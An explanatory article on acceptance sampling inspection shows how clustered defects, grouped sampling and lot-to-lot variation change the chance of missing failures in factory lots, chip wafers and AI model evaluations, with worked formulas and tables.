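# Why random inspection sampling misses clustered failures in engineered and AI systems

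## How inspection by sampling works and where it assumes independence

Sampling inspection means checking some of the items in a collection and judging the whole collection by the result. Factories use it to accept or reject shipments of parts, and AI developers do something similar when they read a few hundred of a model's answers before releasing it. Suppose a buyer receives 10,000 machined parts, measures 100 chosen at random and finds nothing wrong. The arithmetic for deciding about the other 9,900 is about a century old. It relies on assumptions about chance, and clustered failures violate some, but not all, of them.

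The 10,000 parts are the lot, and each part is a unit. The final draft of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO)'s *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025) defines a lot as a definite amount of a product, material or service, made up under essentially the same conditions and collected together. A defect is a failure to meet a requirement tied to the unit's use. ISO mostly writes "non-conformity" because "defect" has legal overtones in product liability. The buyer's 100 parts form a simple random sample if every possible set of 100 parts had the same chance of being chosen. In practice, the buyer numbers the parts and uses a random-number generator to select 100, which takes more work than taking them from the top of the nearest crate.

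### The chance of finding nothing

Suppose that D of the N units in the lot are defective and the inspector draws n. The miss probability, the chance that the sample contains none of the D, is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The top line counts the samples that avoid every defective unit and the bottom line counts all the samples there are. Drawing the parts one at a time gives the same answer: the first draw avoids the defective units with probability (N − D)/N, the next with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for n draws, all multiplied together. This is the hypergeometric formula. It requires a fixed lot, a simple random sample and an inspector who recognises every defect on sight. It has no term for where in the lot the defective units lie or how they came to be defective.

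The binomial formula is simpler:

(1 − p)^n

Here each inspected unit is defective with the same probability p, independently of all the others. The Poisson formula goes one step further and replaces the count of defective units with a count of defects, which may fall several to a unit or anywhere along a weld:

e^(−np)

In this version np is the average number of defects that a sample of that size would contain, and the defects must occur independently and at a constant average rate. When p is small the Poisson formula is also a good approximation to the binomial. For the buyer's 100 parts from 10,000, the three give these chances of finding nothing:

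| Defective parts in the lot | Hypergeometric | Binomial | Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 90.4% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 100 (1%) | 36.4% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| 300 (3%) | 4.7% | 4.8% | 5.0% |

So a lot with 100 bad parts passes more than a third of the time, even with no clustering. The columns nearly agree because the sample is only 1% of the lot, so the choice of formula makes little difference here. It matters more when the sample is a large part of the lot. If the lot holds 200 parts, two of them bad, and the inspector checks 100, the true miss probability is 24.9%, while the binomial formula still gives 36.6%.

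The table also shows why inspecting a fixed percentage is a poor rule. A 1% sample is 100 parts from a lot of 10,000 but only five from a lot of 500, and if 1% of the lot is defective, a sample of five will include no defective parts about 95% of the time. ISO's introduction to its inspection standards, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2017), groups fixed-percentage sampling with convenience samples taken at haphazard times and advises against both because their risks are unknown.

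### The operating characteristic curve

A single-sampling plan has two parameters, the sample size n and the acceptance number c, which is the largest number of defective units the sample can contain for the buyer to still accept the lot. The plan's operating characteristic curve shows the probability of acceptance for each true share of defective units in the lot. The buyer in the example accepts only a sample with no defective units, so c is 0 and the curve shows the miss probability.

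Buyer and supplier usually settle two points on the curve. The acceptable quality level is a share of defective units that both sides agree to tolerate, and the producer's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a lot of that quality anyway. The rejectable quality level is a higher share that the buyer wants to reject, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot that bad. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives 5% as the standard value for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk.

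By those conventions the 100-part plan has an acceptable level of about 0.05% and a rejectable level of about 2.3%. Between those levels, which differ by a factor of more than forty, whether a lot passes depends heavily on luck. Plans with steeper curves narrow this range but require larger samples. A plan from the same chapter checks 134 parts from a lot of 1,000 and allows three bad ones; it accepts 96.6% of lots with 1% defective and 7.8% of lots with 5% defective. In another example from the chapter, for a lot of 500 with the acceptable level held at 5%, lowering the rejectable level from 15% to 8% raises the sample from 51 units to 226, nearly half the lot.

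### What a clean sample proves

Often nobody knows p, and the inspector has only the bare fact of no failures in n trials. The textbook confidence interval is useless here, since its width comes from the observed failure rate, and with an observed rate of zero it collapses to a single point. The way out is to ask how high p could be before a clean result became implausible. Set the probability of seeing no failures to 5%:

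(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback trace the rule to a 1981 paper by Louis and a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it, for n above 30, to doctors reading reports of operations with no complications.

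With n = 300 the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The exact solution of the equation is 0.994%, so the shortcut is very close. The bound means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, 300 clean trials in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is probably zero, or even low enough for the job. The buyer's 100 clean parts bound the defective share at about 3%, so a lot of 10,000 could still contain about 300 bad parts. To bound a failure rate at one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

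All of this hangs on the word "independent".

### From Bell Laboratories to ISO 2859

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the first widely used tables of sampling plans at the Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s and early 1930s. If a lot failed, inspectors checked every remaining unit and replaced the defective ones, which limited the average share of defective units in the outgoing product. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example with lots of 2,000, samples of 50 and an acceptance number of 2, in which the average share defective after inspection stays below about 2.7% however bad the incoming product is.

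During the Second World War, the United States military needed to accept munitions without testing every round, so it built its own sampling schemes. These became MIL-STD-105, which spread far beyond defence contracts before the Army stopped supporting it in 1995. Its civilian descendants include the American standard ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 and the international standard ISO 2859-1. ISO published the third edition of ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, in January 2026. A buyer using the ISO standard looks up n and c from the lot size and the acceptable quality level, then follows switching rules that tighten inspection after bad results and relax it after good ones.

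The standard depends on drawing a random sample from each lot. It uses the binomial distribution for counts of defective units and the Poisson for counts of defects. Both distributions assume independence, and statisticians later devised separate plans for clustered defects. ISO limits the standard to a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process. It tells users with several producers or processes to apply the standard to each separately.

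### What clustering means

Failures are clustered when they are more concentrated in place, time or kind than independent occurrence would produce.

- Clustering in space: corrosion pits gather at the low point of a pipe where water collects, and an AI service's corrupted answers may all come from one faulty server.
- Clustering in time: a chipped cutting tool spoils every part until someone changes it, and a bad software update can degrade a chatbot's replies for an hour.
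- Clustering by shared cause: several pumps fail because one crew fitted them all with the wrong seal, and two AI models give the same wrong answer because both learned from the same mislabelled data.

The same event often fits more than one description. The chipped tool is also a shared cause, and if the parts go into crates in the order they come off the machine, the defective parts will be clustered in space too.

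### Three assumptions inside one word

People who call an inspection "random" may mean that the inspector chose the units at random, that the units fail independently of one another, or that the uninspected units resemble the inspected ones. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, and clustering undermines some more than others.

Random selection depends on the inspector's procedure, so the inspector can guarantee it whatever the parts are like. When individual units are drawn at random, the hypergeometric formula is exact for any arrangement of the defects. But the ISO draft notes that a sampling plan does not contain the rules for drawing the sample, so a buyer can follow the tabulated n and c exactly and still fail to sample randomly by taking all 100 parts from one crate.

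Giving every part an equal chance of inspection, as a technical report from ISO (2007) assumes, is a weaker condition than simple random sampling. Suppose the lot comes in 100 crates of 100, and the inspector picks one crate at random and checks everything in it. Every part has the same 1-in-100 chance of inspection, but two parts from different crates can never appear in the same sample, so the hypergeometric formula for single parts doesn't apply. Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision from this kind of grouping with the design effect.

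The binomial formula needs independent trials, which random sampling can supply even when failures are not independent. An inspector cannot make the failures themselves independent, because that depends on the process that makes or runs the units. If 300 parts are drawn at random from a lot of a million, the draws are almost perfectly independent because the random numbers are, even if every bad part came off the same machine in the same hour. The rule of three then holds for that lot. If the inspector instead takes 300 consecutive parts, or tests a model with 300 prompts written from a single template, the trials are independent only if the process makes the failures independent. For example, if a machine turns out runs of 100 parts that are either all good or all bad, three complete runs amount to only three trials. If all three runs are good, the upper bound on the share of bad runs is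 63%, but an inspector who counts 300 trials would report 1%.

The same assumption appears in reliability calculations, where it can instead overstate the risk of failure. In *Challenges and opportunities for high-quality battery production at scale*, Attia, Moch and Herring (2024) estimate the reliability of a battery pack by raising the reliability of one cell to the power of the number of cells, assuming that one dead cell makes the whole pack fail. For a pack of 100 cells, each 99.9% reliable, the result is about 90.5%, so nearly one pack in ten fails. This calculation is valid only if cells fail independently. If the same number of bad cells all came from one spoiled batch and went into the same packs, as few as one pack in a thousand would fail.

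The remaining assumption is that uninspected units resemble inspected ones. Random selection justifies this, within a known margin of error, for every unit that could have been drawn, but not for a stretch of pipe under a road that the crew could not reach, next month's shipment, or users who arrive after the test with questions nobody thought to ask. The inspector can't calculate whether conditions are the same in those cases and needs some other reason to believe it. ISO's skip-lot procedure deliberately assumes that they are. After ten good lots in a row from a qualified producer, the buyer may inspect only two lots in five, chosen at random, and accept the rest without inspection.

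A unit can also behave differently later than it did at inspection. Attia and colleagues point out that many battery defects are latent, meaning they are present when the cell leaves the factory but give no electrical sign until they cause a failure. A defective cell can therefore pass an electrical test.

Battery makers nonetheless rely on sampling for their expensive tests, since a large factory produces nearly 70 cells a second. They draw conclusions about the untested cells partly by assuming that failures cluster. When a sampled cell fails, engineers look for the process step or machine responsible and suspect the other cells that went through it. Attia and colleagues, who work at the company Glimpse, describe this as a core assumption of sampling-based inspection, and say that production faults often, but not always, trace back to one or two suspect steps.

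## When clustering changes the chance of missing a failure

In the earlier example of a lot of 10,000 parts, 100 are defective and an inspector checks 100. If the inspector draws the parts one at a time at random, the chance of finding no defective parts is 36.4%, whether they are scattered through every crate or all in one. Clustering therefore doesn't make the defects easier to miss with this kind of sample, although many people expect it to.

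If the parts are numbered from 1 to 10,000 and S is the set of defective numbers, a sample misses every defect when all its numbers come from the 9,900 outside S. There are C(9,900, 100) such samples whichever 100 numbers S contains, and in a simple random sample each possible set of 100 is equally likely. Moving a defect from one crate to another therefore changes which samples miss every defect, but not the chance of drawing one of them. The same counting works for samples with exactly one defect, or two, and so on, so the plan's whole operating characteristic curve doesn't depend on how the defects are arranged.

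The order of drawing doesn't matter either. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates this with a bag of black and white balls. Over many repetitions, the chance of white is the same on the nth draw as on the first. The draws affect each other a little, because each defective part drawn leaves one fewer behind. The correlation between any two draws is −1/(N − 1), or about −0.0001 here, which is why the hypergeometric chance of 36.4% is slightly below the binomial 36.6%.

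Inspectors often require a consignment to be well mixed when they don't need it to be. A common rule in the fruit trade is to check 600 pieces from a consignment, which will detect an infestation of 0.5% with 95% confidence. *Inferring fruit infestation prevalence* adds the condition that the consignment be large and well mixed. Mixing doesn't matter if the inspector draws 600 single fruits at random, but it does if the inspector opens a few cartons and checks everything inside.

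### Checking whole blocks

Now put the 10,000 parts in 1,000 blocks of ten neighbours, and let the 100 defects fill ten whole blocks. The inspector still checks 100 parts, but picks ten blocks at random and looks at every part in them. The inspection misses if all ten chosen blocks come from the 990 good ones:

C(990, 10) / C(1,000, 10) = 90.4%

The number of parts checked, the number of defects, and each part's 1-in-100 chance of inspection haven't changed, but the chance of a miss has risen from about a third to nine-tenths.

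| How the inspector samples | Defects scattered at random | Defects filling ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 single parts | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Ten blocks of ten | 36.4% | 90.4% |

Clustering raises the chance of missing a failure only when both the defects and the inspected parts are grouped. If the defects are scattered at random, every set of 100 parts is equally likely to include one, so inspecting ten blocks of ten works as well as inspecting 100 single parts.

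All four inspections find one defect on average. When both the defects and the sampling are grouped, however, an inspection finds nothing nine times in ten and usually finds ten defects the other time. The estimate of the defective share is still unbiased, so the average over many inspections would be right, but an inspector who does only one will probably report a clean lot.

If the inspector can reach more blocks, checking one part from each of 100 randomly chosen blocks lowers the miss probability to 34.7%. This is slightly better than the simple random sample because no two checks fall in the same block. Inspectors usually don't do this because it requires more travel or opening more crates.

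### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a formula for what grouping costs. Score each part 1 if it is defective and 0 if it is good. With a defective share of p, one score has variance p(1 − p). Let ρ be the intraclass correlation, the correlation between the scores of two parts in the same block. The variance of a block's total is the sum of b single variances and b(b − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of parts:

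b·p(1 − p) + b(b − 1)·ρ·p(1 − p) = b·p(1 − p) × [1 + (b − 1)ρ]

Independent parts would give only b·p(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It is the same for one block or for many, provided the inspector chooses the blocks independently (or from a lot so large that it makes no difference). Dividing the number of parts checked by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

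effective sample size = n / [1 + (b − 1)ρ]

In the example, parts in the same block are always alike, so ρ is 1 and the design effect is 1 + 9 = 10. The 100 parts therefore provide as much information as ten independent ones. The probability that ten independent parts are all good is 0.99^10, or 90.4%. When the defects lie at random, ρ is nearly 0 and the design effect is about 1, so the 100 parts count as 100 independent checks.

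Real correlations are mostly far below 1. *Efficient design of geographically-defined clusters with spatial autocorrelation* (Watson, 2020) cites a survey of trials run in organisations such as hospitals and schools, where correlations ranged from 0 to 0.415 and the great majority were under 0.1. Designers of trials and surveys typically assume 0.01 to 0.05. Those figures describe people, and there is no reason to expect corroded pipes or chatbot errors to match them.

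Even a small ρ greatly reduces the effective sample size when the blocks are big. Suppose a tester writes three templates, makes 100 prompts from each, and the results within a template have a correlation of only 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 300 prompts give about as much information as 50 independent ones. If the model passes them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 6% rather than 1%. (Researchers who score AI models make the same kind of correction when they report clustered standard errors.) More prompts from the same templates would hardly help, because as the blocks grow, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling equal to the number of blocks divided by ρ, which here is 60.

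Items checked by the same inspector can form a block, just as neighbours in space can. *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) models m inspectors who divide n items equally among themselves, and presumes that different inspectors would get different results even on the same items. If four people check 25 parts each and one of them has a badly set gauge, that person's 25 results go wrong together. With 25 parts per inspector, a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same inspector gives a design effect of 3.4. Arrangement invariance doesn't protect against this because the clustering arises after the sample is drawn.

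The formula treats every pair of points in a block as equally alike. With corrosion and disease, though, two points a metre apart are usually more alike than two at opposite ends of a field. Watson therefore lets the correlation fall with distance and calculates the resulting effective sample size. In one of his examples, 20 observations from a single area are worth about 10.8 independent ones, while 20 split evenly between two areas are worth about 14.6.

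### Between independent and identical

Blocks that are all good or all bad are an extreme case. A more realistic block has its own failure rate, somewhat higher or lower than the average, and the beta-binomial model describes lots of this sort. It has two steps. First each block gets a defective share of its own from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Then each part in the block is good or bad independently, at that block's rate. The average share is α/(α + β), and the intraclass correlation is

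ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

Health researchers use the beta-binomial model to decide from a sample whether a district has a problem. Their method, lot quality assurance sampling, comes from factory inspection. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* describes its basic form as relying on the binomial distribution. The binomial assumption fails when surveyors visit a few villages and test many people in each. *Two-stage lot quality assurance sampling framework for monitoring and evaluation*, on neglected tropical diseases, uses a beta distribution for the variation in prevalence between clusters and a binomial distribution for the number of positive tests within each cluster, and it allows for false test results.

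To apply the model to the 10,000 parts, keep p at 1% and set ρ to 0.2. Then α + β = 1/0.2 − 1 = 4, which makes α 0.04 and β 3.96. The chance that all ten parts in a block are good is

(β/(α + β)) × ((β + 1)/(α + β + 1)) × … × ((β + 9)/(α + β + 9))

The first factor is 3.96/4, or 99%. The second is 4.96/5, or 99.2%, and the tenth is about 99.7%. Each good part makes it more likely that the block is a good one, so the next part is more likely to be good too, and we learn less from inspecting it. The ten factors multiply to 94.7%, compared with 90.4% for independent parts. The chance that ten such blocks all come up clean is 0.947^10, or about 58%.

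| ρ within blocks | Design effect | Effective sample size | Miss probability from effective sample size | Miss probability from beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 69 | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 36 | 69.8% | 58.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 74.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 90.4% | 90.4% |

The last two columns agree in the first and last rows but differ in between. The design effect describes variance, but the chance of finding no failures depends on the shape of the whole distribution, which ρ does not determine. For example, if one block in five is either all good or all bad and the parts in the other blocks are independent, ρ is also 0.2, but the miss probability is 44%. Effective sample size is therefore a reliable guide to the precision of an estimate, but it only roughly indicates the risk of finding no failures when some exist.

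Statisticians disagree in practice about how much of that shape to assume. *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* describes one method, by Hedt and colleagues, that commits to the beta-binomial, and another, by Hund and Pagano, that leaves the distribution open and simply multiplies the binomial variance by the design effect. The second assumes less, and gives no exact answer to the question of how often a clustered problem yields a spotless sample. (Where inspectors count defects instead of defective units, the negative binomial distribution does the corresponding job.)

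Suppose the 600 fruits inspected under the fruit rule come from 30 cartons of 20, and infestation within cartons follows a beta-binomial distribution with a ρ of 0.2. If 0.5% of the fruit is infested, the chance of missing the infestation is 32%, rather than the 5% given by the rule.

### Harm that a random sample does not prevent

Clustered failures are easier to miss when inspectors sample units in groups. This is the best-understood problem clustering causes for inspection, and drawing single units at random fixes it. Clustering can also cause problems when the sample is drawn properly.

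A simple random sample covers only the units that could have been in it. If a company draws 1,000 chatbot answers at random from Monday's traffic, it learns a good deal about Monday, and about the other days too if failures are spread evenly through the week. But if a bad update causes failures only on Thursday afternoon, no increase in Monday's sample will find them. If the company chooses periods at random instead, it can calculate the chance of missing a failure, but it must treat each period as a block. A reviewer who picks five hours out of 100 at random and reads every answer in them will miss a fault confined to one hour 95% of the time. A buyer who opens one lot in five, chosen at random, has an 80% chance of leaving a single bad lot unopened.

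A sample can also give the right average when the average doesn't determine the loss. Suppose the 10,000 units are bolts in a structure, ten to a joint, and a joint fails once four of its bolts have broken. One per cent of the bolts are broken. If the breaks fall at random, the chance that any of the 1,000 joints fails is about 1 in 500, but if the breaks fill ten joints, all ten fail. A simple random sample of bolts has the same distribution of results in both cases, and a large one would correctly put the broken share at about 1%. The loss depends on how many neighbouring bolts fail together, which counting single bolts doesn't measure. Redundant computer systems present the same problem when their components fail at the same time or on the same inputs.

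Whether clustering helps or harms depends on how the system is structured. In the battery packs described by Attia and colleagues, one dead cell disables a pack, so concentrating the bad cells in a few packs leaves the rest working. In a system that tolerates a few failures but collapses under many, clustering makes collapse more likely.

An inspector can also find a clustered failure without recognising that it is clustered. With the defects in ten full blocks, a simple random sample of 100 finds at least one bad part about 64% of the time, but the chance that it includes two from the same block is only about 4%. An inspector who finds a fault therefore nearly always sees just one or two isolated ones, with no sign that each has nine bad neighbours. Checking whole blocks finds the defects only 9.6% of the time, but when it does, the inspector sees ten bad parts in a row and is very unlikely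 to miss the pattern.

Factory control charts are built around this tradeoff. Walter Shewhart's charts plot measurements in order of production, with limits calculated from the output itself, and a point outside the limits signals that something specific has gone wrong. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) shows a chart that plots the average of five successive items at a time. Successive items are so alike that they make a poor sample for estimating the quality of a day's output, but that similarity is useful for noticing that the machine has just changed. An inspector who prefers to draw single units can recover some of this benefit by recording where and when each one was made and checking the neighbours of any that fail.

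### What a sample reveals about the rest of its lot

When a buyer inspects a long series of lots, the lots are themselves blocks, and this time clustering works in the inspector's favour.

The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* examines a plan that takes five units from each lot of 50 and rejects the lot if any of them is defective. The product averages 4% defective, and the defects are spread randomly among the lots. All five units are good with probability 0.96^5, so the buyer accepts 81.5% of the lots. The accepted lots are 3.6% defective.

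That is a small improvement for sending back nearly a fifth of the deliveries, and all of it comes from the five units the inspector looked at. In an accepted lot, those five are good and the other 45 still average 4% defective, so the whole lot averages 1.8 defective units in 50, or 3.6%. In a rejected lot, the uninspected 45 also average 4% defective. Removing the defective units found in the sample leaves that lot about 3.7% defective, which is, for practical purposes, as good as the lots the buyer accepted.

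Alexander Mood proved the general result in 1943. If the number of defects per lot follows a binomial distribution with a fixed, known p, the number of defects in a random sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot. Each unit is then like an independent toss of the same biased coin, so seeing five of the tosses doesn't change the odds on the other 45.

It is tempting to conclude that sampling a lot is useless, and two writers in the magazine *Quality Australia*, Allison and Ude, did so in 1991. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ...... A Response*, showed where they had gone wrong. The lot includes the sample. If the sample contains r defects, the expected number in the whole lot is

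(N − n)p + r

which for the textbook plan is 1.8 + r. So a bad sample does mean a worse lot, by exactly the number of bad units in the sample. The correlation between the two counts is √(n/N), here about 0.32. But if the supplier replaces those bad units with good ones that it has tested, as Barnett points out, the only defects left are in the part that nobody inspected, and the sample result has no bearing on how many there are.

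Real lots need not be binomial. Let V be the variance, from lot to lot, of the number of defects in a lot. For a random sample from each lot, the covariance between the defects in the sample and the defects in the remainder is

[n(N − n) / (N(N − 1))] × [V − Np(1 − p)]

A binomial distribution has V = Np(1 − p), so the covariance is zero, as Mood's theorem states. If a supplier put exactly two bad units in every lot, V would be zero and the covariance negative, because each bad unit found would leave one fewer in the remainder. If some lots are much worse than others, V exceeds the binomial figure and a bad sample makes a bad remainder more likely. V can also be written as Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ], where the bracketed factor is the design effect with the whole lot as the block. This kind of correlation makes a sample of blocks within a lot less informative, but when the blocks are whole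 lots, it allows a sample to distinguish good lots from bad ones.

The textbook plan behaves very differently as ρ rises, with the average held at 4%:

| How lots vary | Lots rejected | Defective share of uninspected units, accepted lots | Defective share of uninspected units, rejected lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial (ρ = 0) | 18.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Beta-binomial (ρ = 0.2) | 13.4% | 1.8% | 18.4% |
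| Each lot all good or all bad (ρ = 1) | 4.0% | 0% | 100% |

In the middle row, the buyer rejects fewer lots, and the unchecked part of the rejected lots is ten times worse than the unchecked part of the accepted lots.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used Mood's theorem to argue against sampling plans altogether. Puntel's master's thesis, *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden* (1995), describes the rule he proposed instead. If inspecting a unit costs k1 and letting a bad one into production costs k2, the rule is to inspect nothing when the share of bad units, p, is below k1/k2, and everything when it is above. With a $1 inspection and a $50 loss, the break-even share is 2%. The rule is sound under Mood's premises, because a sample that carries no information about the rest of its lot can't justify treating the rest of one lot differently from the rest of another.

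Puntel's objections are mostly practical. The rule needs an accurate p, which takes inspection to obtain and may drift afterwards. The costs depend on figures from several departments, and an analyst who is unsure of them will tend to overstate k2 and end up inspecting everything. Puntel is wrong to argue that Mood's theorem should count equally against control charts, which also rely on samples. The theorem takes p as known and constant, while charts are used to detect changes in p. Barnett's algebra shows that a sample drawn from a lot is as good for detecting those changes as one taken straight from the production line. The theorem also doesn't apply to a buyer who doesn't know p to begin with. For that buyer, a sample is evidence about p, and through p about every unit the process makes, including the rest of the lot.

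Whether Mood's premises hold depends on how factories behave. Deming himself wrote in 1975 that a state of statistical control, in which only random variation is left, "is not a natural state for a manufacturing process", and that a manufacturer reaches it by eliminating special causes one at a time. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, reported that in his experience a beta-binomial fitted most real distributions of lot quality rather well. The exceptions were outliers, lots made after the process had gone out of control and before anyone noticed. He gave no data for this in the paper, but both he and Deming described production that ordinarily varies from lot to lot and occasionally goes badly wrong.

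Hald concluded on economic grounds that if a process is in perfect binomial control, with no outliers, the producer should accept every lot without inspection. The purpose of sampling is to protect against outliers and, where ordinary lots also vary, to sort those lots. Hald also asked why the classic Dodge–Romig plans had served industry well even though they assume binomial lots. In his example, 5% of ordinary lots were worse than the rejectable level. For small and medium lots, where the lot size multiplied by that level was between 10 and 200, the plans achieved at least 94% of the best possible efficiency. For very large lots, where the product was 2,000, they achieved 81%.

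*Risk assessment of the entry of Pantoea stewartii subsp. stewartii* applies the same reasoning to a plant disease. The bacterium can reach Europe in American maize seed, at levels so low that most samples would contain none of it. The panel concluded that testing would be more effective if the share of infected seed varied between consignments. It found no information on how much the share varies, so its calculations only illustrate the principle.

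A supplier could also remove the variation between lots, on purpose or for convenience. The textbook's 4% case applies to a process in statistical control, but it applies equally to product that someone has mixed thoroughly before dividing it into lots. If a supplier blends the output of a good machine with that of a bad one, the buyer receives the same number of defective parts as before but can no longer use sampling to find and return the bad machine's share.

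## Acceptance sampling plans for clustered defects

A chip factory makes many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cuts them apart. In 1964 the engineer Murphy found that the Poisson formula predicted far too few good chips when the chips were large. Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Rudnev, in *Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture*, explain that faults gather in some regions of a wafer and leave others clean, so the same number of faults ruins fewer chips. In their worked example, a chip has more than 60 million components and one component in ten million is faulty. The Poisson formula predicts that 0.12% of such chips will be good, while a clustered model predicts 49%.

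For a given average defect density, clustering leaves more chips free of defects than the Poisson formula predicts. This benefits the manufacturer, but it also makes a clean sample weaker evidence of a low defect density than the formula suggests, and an acceptance plan has to allow for this.

### The negative binomial model

The usual repair keeps the Poisson formula for each wafer but lets the average number of defects differ from wafer to wafer. Murphy gave this average a triangular distribution and Seeds an exponential one. Okabe and colleagues, and Charles Stapper of IBM, chose the gamma distribution, a flexible curve over the positive numbers with a shape parameter α. If a sample from one wafer contains λ defects on average, averaging e^(−rate) over the gamma curve gives the chance that it contains none:

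(1 + λ/α)^(−α)

This is the probability of a zero count under the negative binomial distribution, which has variance λ + λ²/α, whereas a Poisson count has variance λ. A small α means strong clustering, and as α grows the formula approaches the Poisson value e^(−λ).

Suppose an inspector takes 30 chips from a single wafer, in a process that averages one defect per ten chips. The sample should contain three defects on average. With α = 0.5 the chance of seeing none is 7^(−0.5), or 38%, against 5% under the Poisson formula. The result improves quickly if the same 30 chips come from more wafers:

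| Source of the 30 chips | Chance of finding no defects |
|---|---|
| One wafer | 37.8% |
| Three wafers, ten chips from each | 19.2% |
| Thirty wafers, one chip from each | 6.5% |
| Poisson formula | 5.0% |

Sampling more chips from the same wafer lowers the miss probability very slowly. To reduce it to 5%, 1 + 2λ would have to reach 400, which means about 200 expected defects and a sample of about 2,000 chips. Sampling ten chips from each of six wafers would lower the miss probability to 3.7% with only 60 chips.

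Clustering also hurts both buyer and supplier under plans that tolerate a few defects. Suppose the buyer accepts if a one-wafer sample contains at most three defects. When the process averages one defect per sample, the buyer wrongly rejects 2% of the time under the Poisson model, but 8% under the negative binomial model with α = 0.5. When the process averages eight, the chance of acceptance is 4% under the Poisson model and 50% under the negative binomial. Changing the acceptance number cannot fix both errors, because raising it helps the supplier at the buyer's expense.

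Bogdanov and colleagues give typical values of α between about 0.3 and 7, and say that clustering effectively disappears above 4 or 5. That approximation may be good enough for predicting how many chips will work, but it is less safe for an inspector relying on a clean sample. If a sample is expected to contain three defects and α = 5, the chance of finding none is 9.5%, nearly double the Poisson figure.

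Their main contribution is to let the fault rate vary between blocks of a wafer, between wafers in a production batch, and between batches. Suppose each level adds as much variance to the fault count of a small region as Poisson scatter does. The correlation between two regions is then 3/4 if they are in the same block, 1/2 if they are in different blocks of the same wafer, and 1/4 if they are on different wafers of the same batch. So if a lot contains several batches, taking chips from many wafers of one batch reduces the correlation but doesn't remove it. If the lot is a single batch, the variation between batches doesn't matter, because the buyer wants to know the quality of that batch.

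### Plans built on a clustered distribution

Albin and Friedman (1989), in *The Impact of Clustered Defect Distributions in IC Fabrication*, designed acceptance plans using a model of clustered defects and compared them with Poisson plans. In the abstract, they call the difference "dramatic" but don't quantify it. A library catalogue lists the paper under "Neyman Distribution", so they probably used that model.

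In the best-known version of that distribution, Neyman's Type A, clusters land at random and each contains a Poisson number of defects. A sample with m clusters on average, and φ defects per cluster, is clean with probability

exp(−m × (1 − e^(−φ)))

With an average of half a cluster per sample and six defects per cluster, the number of defects in a sample has a mean of three and a variance of 21, the same as in the negative binomial example with α = 0.5. But the chance of finding no defects is 61%, compared with 38% in that example. To reduce it to 5%, the sample must contain about three clusters on average, which makes it six times as large as the Poisson plan requires. An inspector who has measured only the mean and variance can't tell which of the two examples applies.

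If the clusters are small enough to fit on one chip, the number of defects in a random sample of chips still doesn't follow a Poisson distribution. The arrangement of defective chips in a lot doesn't affect how many of them a simple random sample is likely to contain, but this rule applies to defective chips rather than individual defects, and six defects on one chip make only one defective chip. A contract that limits *defects per chip* therefore needs a clustered model even when the sampling is random, while one that limits the share of defective chips does not.

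Control charts have the same problem. Friedman and Albin (1991), in *Clustered defects in IC fabrication*, report that standard charts for defects in chip factories often give false alarms. If a sample averages three defects, a chart with its limit three Poisson standard deviations above the mean will signal at nine or more. That should happen about once in 260 samples, but with clustering at α = 0.5 it happens once in ten, even when the process hasn't changed. Friedman (1989) suggested that in many cases a new sample size or new limits would be enough, although heavy clustering rules out some charts. Widening the limits is risky because the extra variance may come from a process that has gone wrong, so Friedman and Albin say the engineer must first find out whether it does.

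### Solar modules, inspected twice

The plans described so far count defects. *Sampling Plans for Control-Inspection Schemes Under Independent and Dependent Sampling Designs* (Steland, 2014) instead uses measurements of solar modules' power output, taken when a shipment is delivered and again after a period in service. A module is defective if its output is at or below a limit set slightly under the nominal value.

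At delivery the inspector measures n₁ modules and calculates

T₁ = √n₁ × (average output − limit) / S

where S is the standard deviation of earlier measurements from the production line. If T₁ exceeds a threshold c₁, the buyer accepts the shipment. At the later inspection the inspector measures n₂ modules, corrects their output for the expected ageing, and computes T₂ in the same way. The shipment passes again if T₁ + T₂ exceeds another threshold, c₂. Adding the two scores means that a shipment which only just passed at delivery needs a better result later. The correction assumes that the rate of ageing is already known, and Steland concedes that even its yearly average is hard to estimate.

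A shipment must pass inspection both at delivery and in service, so its overall chance of acceptance is the chance of passing at delivery multiplied by the chance of passing in service, given that it passed at delivery. If the producer's total risk is set at 10% and the risk at delivery is 3%, the in-service inspection can have a risk of 7.2%.

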